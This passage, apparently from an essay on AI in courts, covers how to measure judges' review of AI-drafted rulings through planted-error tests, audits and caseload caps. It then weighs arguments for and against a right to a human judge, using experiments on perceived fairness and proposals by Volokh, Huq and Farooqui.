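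Software could also show how likely each output is to be wrong. *A Risk Assessment of a Pretrial Risk Assessment Tool* (Faddoul, Ruhrmann and Lee, 2020) describes a pretrial tool that attaches an error rate to each prediction and leaves the decision to the judge when the uncertainty is too high. This directs the judge's attention to the cases that need it most. The approach suits risk scores because their error rates can be calculated from past outcomes. It would be riskier with drafts, because the software can give an invented precedent the same low error estimate as a real one, and a reviewer who trusts that estimate may not look the precedent up.

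### Planted errors and audits

A court cannot calculate c or w without knowing which outputs were wrong. Planting errors partly solves this problem. Airports already test baggage screeners by adding images of weapons to X-rays of ordinary bags. A court could take drafts from closed cases, check them thoroughly, insert false quotations or wrong dates into some, and leave the rest unchanged. The share of planted errors that reviewers find gives an estimate of c, and their changes to the unaltered drafts give an estimate of w.

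A court would need a fairly large test to measure how well reviewers catch planted errors. If they catch 30 of 50, the measured rate is 60%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 45% to 75%. Invented cases are easy to insert and fairly easy to find, so a test made up only of them would overstate how well reviewers catch errors. The test should also include real cases cited for points they do not support, as in *Farris*, and summaries that leave out documents.

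Courts should not test reviewers by planting errors in live cases, even if they promise to remove the errors before the ruling is issued. Sooner or later someone would forget to remove one, and a litigant would be harmed. If courts use closed cases instead, reviewers may realise they are being tested and read more carefully than usual. Mixing the test drafts with ordinary training work would help a little.

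Audits examine real decisions. Independent lawyers could recheck a random sample of AI-assisted rulings after the judge has signed them, without knowing what the AI had proposed. If the court has kept the AI's draft, the auditors can then compare it with the final ruling and see which errors the judge fixed, missed or added. The sample should include rulings the judge left unchanged, because that is where missed errors will be.

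An audit works best for citations, dates and sums of money. Two careful auditors may disagree about whether a witness was believable. Their disagreement reflects the difficulty of the case, so the court can't use it to judge the quality of the review.

Small differences are also very hard to detect. A court would need about 12,000 reviewed and 12,000 unreviewed outputs to distinguish an error rate of 1% from one of 1.39% with reasonable confidence. That is more than the Utah trial had in total. A single courthouse will rarely have enough cases, so courts would have to pool their results and agree on a common definition of an error. A small audit can still find serious faults. Twenty rulings would be enough to expose a tool that fails the same way every time.

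Each reviewer should see their own results. A judge who keeps jailing people for having an out-of-state address may not know that such an address predicts little. This feedback should be kept somewhat separate from decisions about promotion and discipline, or judges may protect themselves by accepting every draft.

### Limits on caseload

These remedies work only if the reviewer has time to use them. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that research on automation bias has found workload affects how people respond to automated advice. Courts mostly buy AI to handle more cases with the same staff, which can leave too little time for review.

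Suppose a judge needs 40 minutes to check a draft properly and has six hours a day for it, enough for nine drafts. If the court sends 30, each gets 12 minutes, and the court has in effect chosen to skip most of the checking. A cap of nine drafts a day would be more honest than requiring the judge to review all 30 carefully.

A minimum reading time for each draft is easier to enforce but weaker, because a judge can leave the document open and do something else. It also wastes time on simple cases. A cap on the number of drafts a judge reviews each day lets the judge spend five minutes on an undisputed debt and two hours on the oven case.

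The cap will lengthen the queue unless the court hires more people or uses AI on fewer tasks. For a judge with as many cases as Karin Schwartz, a strict cap might make some parties wait much longer. Courts could reduce these delays by measuring the AI's error rate for each kind of task and spending most of the review time where that rate is high. They would then have to accept lighter review where the AI is nearly always right, which a rule requiring a human in the loop for every output does not allow.

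## Whether people are owed a human judge

Caps and audits make sense only if it is worth keeping a human at the end of the process. Suppose years of testing show that an AI system decides cases like the oven dispute at least as well as judges do, and can rule within a week. The bakery owner might still object that a person should decide, but that objection would need a basis other than accuracy.

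Many public bodies already assume that people have a right to a human decision. *The right to human decision* lists the African Union, Canada, China, the EU and the United States among those that have endorsed human review of important automated decisions, mostly in ethics guidelines. But Huq (2020) pointed out in *A Right to a Human Decision* that no jurisdiction had defined such a right precisely.

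American law currently calls for human judges. California's constitution requires judges to be people who belong to the bar or have already served as judges. The US Constitution also seems to be written for human judges, since it requires them to take an oath and entitles them to a salary. But voters and legislatures can amend constitutions, so whether they should allow AI judges is still an open question.

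### Judging by results

*Chief Justice Robots* (Volokh, 2019) makes the best-known argument for AI judges. It proposes a contest named after John Henry, the railway worker of American folk song who raced a steam drill. An AI system and perhaps ten average judges write opinions in the same cases, and a panel of experts reads them without knowing who wrote which. Under this proposal, the AI is good enough to be a judge if its opinions persuade the panel at least as often as the average judge's. Findings of fact need a different test, using cases in which the organisers know what happened.

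A system that did well would first draft opinions for judges to review. If the judges almost never had to change its drafts, the court would let it decide cases. Volokh compares this to a law firm making an associate a partner, which replaces checks on each piece of work with one overall judgment of quality.

Kerr and Mathen (2014) had already objected to this approach in *Chief Justice John Roberts is a Robot*. They argued that following a rule means taking part in the social practices that give it meaning, which a machine with no childhood or social history cannot do. Volokh replies that it does not matter whether the system follows rules in some deep sense, as long as experts who expect rulings to follow the law find that its rulings do.

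The contest is a fair test if the panel reads the whole case file. If it reads only the opinions, a ruling that ignored evidence such as the owner's maintenance log could still score well. Promoting the AI because judges almost never change its drafts is riskier, since those judges may just have stopped reading carefully.

If Volokh is right, only the quality of the rulings matters. Defenders of human judges therefore have to identify something valuable that a good ruling from a machine would lack.

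### Being heard by someone who can understand

A court should treat people as having their own view of how the law applies to them. To hear that view properly, a judge must be able to understand what the case means to the person. If a machine cannot understand this, it cannot give the person a proper hearing, even when it reaches the right result.

*Having Your Day in Robot Court* (Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia, 2022) traces the first premise to the legal philosophers Lon Fuller and Jeremy Waldron. Fuller thought the chance to present proofs and reasoned arguments distinguished adjudication from other ways of ordering society. Lord Sumption, a retired justice of the UK Supreme Court, supplied the second premise in a newspaper article in June 2026. According to Scottish Legal News' *Lord Sumption warns AI should never replace human judges*, he thinks AI can help judges with complex fraud cases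 but cannot empathise with people's "failings and their follies". In *The Dawn of the "AI Judge"?* (2025), Browning, a retired Texas appeal judge, likewise counts empathy among the qualities that no AI tool can ever replicate. Browning gives little argument for this, and it is a bold prediction about a technology that changes every few months.

A good reply is that many people never get this kind of hearing from a human judge either. Judges decide many motions on paper, and someone with about 930 civil cases, as Karin Schwartz had, cannot give each litigant much attention. The owner gains nothing from a judge who could understand the case but has no time to read it. A machine that reads every page and answers every argument may do more to make the owner's evidence count.

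The reply only partly answers the objection. A judge who fails to listen breaches a duty, and the litigant can complain. But if machines cannot understand people, no amount of funding or supervision would make them listen in the required sense. This matters most to people who want the court to understand them, such as a parent in a dispute over a child or a defendant awaiting sentence. The bakery owner mainly wants the price of an oven back and may not care whether a human decides the claim.

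### A person who answers for the decision

A Los Angeles court's testing of Learned Hand, a drafting tool, prompted Kralik (2026), a retired judge of that court, to defend his profession in *Keep humans on the bench*. He admits that judges get tired, hold prejudices and make stupid mistakes. But he says they make these mistakes in the open, where appeal courts can correct them and a state commission can discipline the judges. A litigant who suspects an AI system of bias, he writes, has no way to find the programmers.

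He starts from the idea that anyone who uses the state's power against another person should have to answer for it. Only people can explain themselves, feel criticism or lose their jobs over a bad ruling, so he concludes that people should make the rulings.

That conclusion does not quite follow, because a person can answer for a decision without making it. Lawyers already answer for every word an AI system writes in their filings. A chief judge could similarly answer for a court's AI system, with a duty to publish its mistakes and the power to switch it off. This might work better than what happens now, when courts rarely let anyone question judges about how they reached a decision. But the chief judge could explain only why the court uses the system, so if the owner asked why the maintenance log made no difference, nobody could give a first-hand answer.

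Adding a human to each case does not guarantee accountability. In *Humans in the Loop* (2023), the law professors Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price criticise lawmakers for requiring a human without deciding what that person is for. The human might be there to correct errors, give reasons, protect people's dignity or take responsibility, and each job needs different powers and training. A reviewer without the time or authority to do the job may serve only to take the blame for a system they could not control. Tech Policy Press' *Human in the loop systems are no panacea for AI accountability* similarly criticises article 22 of the GDPR for offering no guidance on how to judge the quality of human review.

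### Reasons that were the real grounds

On one view, the losing party should learn why it lost. An AI system can write reasons that support its ruling, but those reasons may not describe how it arrived at the result.

Volokh largely accepts the premises. He wants an AI judge to find the result it can justify most persuasively, even if the justification doesn't describe how the AI actually works. He denies that human judges do much better, because people often don't know why they believed a witness or used their discretion as they did. The war crimes experiment that Posner and Saran repeated with an AI model supports him, since the defendant's attitude influenced federal judges who never mentioned it in their reasons. A court can also test a machine by giving it the same case twice and changing only the defendant's race, which can't be done reliably with a human judge because the judge will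 remember the first case.

Volokh also expects AI judges to give detailed reasons for routine rulings that human judges often announce in one line, such as "motion denied". The bakery owner might therefore learn more about the reasons for a ruling from an AI judge than from a human one.

Judge Sheehan gave the best defence of having judges write their own reasons in the Quebec arbitration case, which is that writing them can change the decision. Perhaps a machine can also change its conclusion while writing, but a judge who only signs the machine's reasons never tests their own first impression by writing it out.

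AUSPUBLAW's *Reason giving without reasoners* (2025) discusses a plan for handling unemployment benefit appeals in Nevada. An AI tool would read the hearing transcript and the documents, then recommend whether to approve, deny or modify the claim, and a human referee would review the recommendation. The state hoped to cut the time per ruling from three hours to five minutes. A referee who agreed would just sign, while one who disagreed would have to revise the document, and the department would investigate the discrepancy. Claimants would receive reasons signed by a person who had hardly had time to think them through. The argument that people are owed real reasons therefore counts against hurried human approval at least as strongly as against AI judges.

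### Mercy and discretion

Rules written for everyone sometimes produce an unjust result for one person. Lord Sumption thinks judges notice this partly through "moral and emotional response", and Kralik writes that judges can be moved to tears and show mercy. If machines have no such responses, they will apply the law too harshly in cases that call for leniency.

The panel in Volokh's contest could choose the wisest and most compassionate rulings as well as the most legally correct ones, and an AI system might win. In his view, people need compassionate judgments more than compassionate judges. That is convincing if mercy is just another feature of a good result, but it misses something if part of mercy's value depends on who shows it. A judge who spares a young offender from prison takes a risk on that person, and the offender may respond to having been trusted. An identical sentence from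 a machine might not have that effect.

Judges also distribute mercy unevenly. Huq writes that their discretion "has had dismaying and socially destructive effects", and the racial disparities in the Virginia sentencing study support this. Decisions about people involve moral and emotional considerations, and Solove and Matsumi (2023) warn in *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans* that human failures in handling these do not show that machines handle them well.

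Mercy is also hardly relevant to the oven dispute, because a judge who took pity on the supplier would be doing so at the bakery owner's expense. The argument from mercy is much stronger in sentencing, where the law deliberately allows judges to be merciful.

### Law's capacity to change

In 1947 the judge Learned Hand, whose name the drafting tool borrows, had to decide whether the owner of a barge should have kept a crewman on board. He expressed the question as a formula. An owner is careless if

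B < P × L

where B is the burden of taking the precaution, P is the probability of an accident and L is the loss it would cause. If a crewman costs $100 and prevents a 1% risk of a $25,000 loss, then P × L is $250 and the owner should have paid for the crewman. Kralik cites the case as an example of the inventive thinking that lets law develop.

He argues more broadly that courts improve the law by meeting new situations and disagreeing about them. If all trial courts used the same system, they would answer a new question the same way, and appeal courts would have fewer views to choose from. The system might also misread a precedent, and then a whole court would repeat the mistake.

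This argument is a weak reason to require a human judge for an ordinary refund claim, because most cases raise no new question of law. It would still apply if machines had imagination, and Kralik himself thinks an AI as inventive as Hand will probably arrive soon. Courts could preserve some disagreement by using several systems from different developers.

The harder question is whose values would shape the new rules. Presidents and voters choose judges partly for their views, and the public can argue about those choices. If a company trained the judge, its staff would make many of the same choices with much less scrutiny. Volokh would hold AI candidates for a supreme court to the standard of the experienced appeal judges who usually get the job, but that standard measures quality and leaves open who should choose.

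### Public acceptance

Courts depend on losing parties to obey their rulings, and research in legal psychology suggests that people obey partly because they think the process was fair. Lord Sumption predicts that people will accept defeat less readily from a machine than from a human. If so, AI judges could weaken the courts even if their rulings were excellent.

Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia tested how fair people think AI judges are. In September 2020 they had 1,710 Americans each read one story about a man who wanted a refund for a camera, bail on a drugs charge, or a lighter sentence for manslaughter. The man always lost. The researchers varied at random whether a human or an algorithm decided, whether the man had a hearing, and whether anyone could work out how each factor had affected the result. They described both kinds of decision-maker as highly competent. Participants rated the fairness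 of the procedure from 1 to 7.

In March 2021 the researchers repeated the experiment with 5,086 people, using only the bail story. The table shows how much each change moved the average rating.

| Change | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| An algorithm decides instead of a human | −0.466 | −0.578 |
| John gets a hearing | +0.297 | +0.287 |
| People can follow how the decision was reached | +0.305 | +0.295 |

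Using an algorithm did not reliably lower ratings more in the manslaughter case than in the camera case. A hearing also raised the algorithm's rating, although John only spoke to a computer that transcribed his words.

In the second experiment, an algorithm that offered a hearing and a decision people could follow scored about as well as a human judge who offered neither. Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia call this "algorithmic offsetting" and see it as a way to make AI judges acceptable. However, people still rated the human higher when both offered the same procedure. When the story included a hearing, the average rating was about 4.9 for the human and 4.3 for the algorithm.

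The researchers also estimated that beliefs about accuracy accounted for 29.3% of the gap and beliefs about thoroughness for 27.3%. Doubts about whether the decision-maker understood John's perspective accounted for 12.0%, and the feeling that he had no voice for only 2.0%. If these figures are right, proof that machines are accurate would increase public acceptance more than a sympathetic manner would. The estimates depend on a strong, unverifiable assumption that no unmeasured trait influenced both these beliefs and the fairness ratings. The participants were also imagining someone else's loss, at a time when few of them had talked to a capable chatbot.

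Newer experiments include a human who reviews the machine's recommendation. *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap* (Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments on sentencing, bail and arbitration, with 7,651 participants in total. Giving a human the final say closed the gap in perceived fairness between AI and human judges, even when that person barely examined the recommendation. The gap closed completely among White and conservative participants but only partly among some others. *AI, Human, and Hybrid Judges* (2026), a smaller study of 264 people, also found that participants rated AI judges' decisions as less fair than human judges' decisions, and viewed joint human and AI decisions much like human ones.

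Attitudes may also depend on the task. According to *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), people saw algorithms and humans as about equally fair at mechanical work such as scheduling, but thought algorithms were less fair than humans at tasks such as hiring. The public might therefore accept a machine that calculates interest on a debt long before it accepts one that decides who is lying.

### Feeling fairly treated and being fairly treated

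A brief human review was enough to close the gap, which is disturbing because a court could win public acceptance by adding a signature without improving its decisions. Nevada's five-minute reviews might satisfy claimants for the same reason.

Suppose an AI draft leaves out the maintenance log and a courteous judge signs it after a quick look. The bakery owner may feel fairly treated because a person seemed to take the case seriously, even though nobody considered the owner's best evidence. Conversely, an AI system might assess the log carefully, address every argument and reach the right result, and the owner might still feel cheated because no person was involved.

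Fair treatment requires a real chance to present evidence, an impartial decision on all of it, and the same law for everyone. Surveys can show whether people believe a court provides these things, but not whether it does. That belief matters because it affects whether people obey courts, and because courts owe the public respect. A court should try to earn it, which it does not do if it lets people think a judge studied a file that the judge hardly opened.

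The argument for human judges from public acceptance is also the one most likely to stop applying. Volokh concedes that public hostility to AI judges may be reason enough to reject them, even if it is irrational. But The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* suggests that people may in time stop preferring human decisions and demand AI ones, which would defeat any case for human judges based only on opinion polls.

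### The cost of insisting on a human

A ruling that comes too late can be worth very little. If a bakery closes while its owner waits for a judge, the right to a human decision has done the owner more harm than good. Morrison (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Courtroom*, points to overloaded American courts where cases last for years. Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights includes the right to a hearing within a reasonable time, so fair trial rights support speed as well as human attention.

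National Law Review's *AI for Judges Is Both Inevitable and a Good Thing, Done Correctly* (2025) argues that AI should help judges rather than replace them. It says American courts receive 66 million filings a year, and it partly blames the resulting delays for a fall in public confidence in the courts from 59% to 35% since 2020. A poll cannot establish that cause, and controversial rulings could also explain the fall. The article promotes specialised products of the kind Learned Hand sells and says they do not invent cases, but earlier tests of specialised legal products do not support that claim.

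Kralik wants to reduce delay by hiring at least 100 more judges. He objects to the court paying $300,000 to help a private company test its product. He has an interest too, since he is affiliated with ADR Services, a private company that provides human arbitrators and forbids them to delegate findings or award drafting to AI. He is right that legislatures caused much of the backlog and could reduce it, but the bakery owner needs a decision before the legislature funds more judges.

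Human judges are also inconsistent. Two people with the same claim can get different results because they had different judges, and the loser has good reason to call that unfair. Learned Hand's chief executive, whose company sells AI meant to reduce this inconsistency, hopes litigants will get "the same justice in Richmond, Virginia as you do in Richmond, California". The two states have different laws, so many of those litigants should get different results. His point is stronger within one courthouse, but even there consistency helps only if the system is usually right.

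A right to a human judge may also benefit the wrong people, because a long queue helps whichever party can more easily wait, as in the tenancy example. In the oven dispute, that is probably the supplier. But abolishing the right would not necessarily help the owner. Wealthy parties could still hire a private arbitrator, while everyone else would have only the machine. Whether that is unjust depends heavily on how good the machine is.

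Huq considers several grounds for a right to a human decision, including accuracy, participation and the giving of reasons, and finds that none supports a general right. He therefore wants to focus on how well decisions are made rather than who makes them, and proposes a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision". A tool's predictions are well calibrated if, for example, about 20 of every 100 defendants to whom it gives a 20% risk of missing court do miss it.

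This works well for bail but poorly for the oven dispute, where no later event will show who should have won. Someone has to decide what counts as a better judgment, and it would be odd to leave that to the system being evaluated. Even if machines decided most cases, Huq's approach would still need people to set the standard.

### Farooqui's six elements

The most detailed recent proposal for a right to a human judge comes from Farooqui, in *Prawo do bycia sądzonym przez człowieka*, an article in English whose Polish title means "The right to be judged by a human". It argues that the fair trial guarantees in the European Convention and in the UN's covenant on civil and political rights already imply such a right, and that lawmakers should state it openly. The right has six elements:

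1. A human judge makes or confirms every final decision and must be satisfied with it on their own reasoning.
2. The court tells the parties about its use of AI and explains in understandable terms how the AI contributed.
3. Parties can challenge an AI-influenced decision before a human judge who had no part in it.
4. The law authorises the use of AI, and a named judge answers for the outcome.
5. Courts test and audit AI systems for accuracy and bias before using them.
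6. AI plays a smaller part as the stakes rise. In small claims it could even make a preliminary decision, as long as a human will review it on request.

To support the proposal, Farooqui cites the Council of Bars and Law Societies of Europe, which called in 2021 for a guaranteed human judge at all stages of a case, and a UN expert on judicial independence, who wrote that a fair tribunal "requires access to a human judge". Recital 61 of the EU's AI Act is not binding, so the article overstates existing law when it treats the recital as a ban on fully automated judgments.

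Farooqui argues that even if AI becomes better than human judges, people may reject a correct decision if the process seems remote. A human check would also protect against rare disasters with little effort. Farooqui concedes that human review would by then be "a very symbolic formality".

That concession undermines the first element, which requires judges to reason for themselves. A symbolic review might comfort the public, as the 2026 experiment suggests, but it would not give the owner a judge who had listened, or reasons that anyone had worked out. It would also offer little protection against disasters, because a judge who treats review as a formality is unlikely to notice one. The six elements do more good if courts take the first one literally, which means paying for the judge's time.

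### What litigants may give up

Farooqui writes that litigants may "insist" on a final decision by a human judge, which suggests that they may also choose not to. The first element removes that choice by requiring a human decision in every case.

American law has faced a similar problem with federal judges, whose lifelong appointments protect their independence. In *Commodity Futures Trading Commission v. Schor* (1986), the US Supreme Court held that this protection serves both the litigant's own interest in an independent judge, which the litigant can waive, and the independence of the courts as an institution, which private parties cannot waive. In *Wellness International Network v. Sharif* (2015), the Court allowed parties to consent knowingly to a final ruling by a bankruptcy judge, who has no lifelong appointment, partly because federal judges with that protection still supervised the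 bankruptcy courts.

The same distinction applies to AI judges. Being heard is mainly for the litigant's benefit. The bakery owner can already agree to a decision on paper, and should be equally free to give up a human listener for a faster result. A consensual scheme can therefore be legitimate even if the owner would otherwise have had a good claim to a human judge.

Mercy also benefits the individual, but letting people waive a human judge is more dangerous in criminal cases. A defendant in jail might accept an AI judge today because a human one is two months away. Federal criminal courts require the prosecution's consent and the judge's approval even for a defendant to give up a jury. For prison sentences, it would be safer to require a human judge and allow no waivers. Parents should not be able to waive a human judge in a dispute about their children either, because the children have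 the most at stake and have not agreed to the waiver.

Real reasons matter to the parties and to the public. The owner and the supplier can reasonably accept a machine's justification for a ruling on the oven that binds only them, but if the ruling will guide later cases, they should not be able to make that choice for everyone it will affect. The argument from legal change supports the same limit, so human judges should keep the final say over rulings that set precedents.

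Litigants should not be able to waive accountability entirely, because a state that enforces a ruling should always have someone who answers for it. But that person need not decide every case. For small civil claims, it could be enough to have a human judge with real power to inspect, correct and stop the AI system. A lack of public acceptance justifies at most a temporary ban on AI judges, which a legislature could lift if attitudes changed.

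As with an opt-out, even a waiver that affects only the litigant is a real choice only if a human judge is available without a long wait. If most people accept AI because it is faster, the court may employ fewer judges, which would lengthen the wait for everyone who refuses and make later waivers less voluntary. A legislature that allows waiver should therefore fund enough judges to hear the remaining cases promptly, even in years when hardly anyone asks for a human judge.
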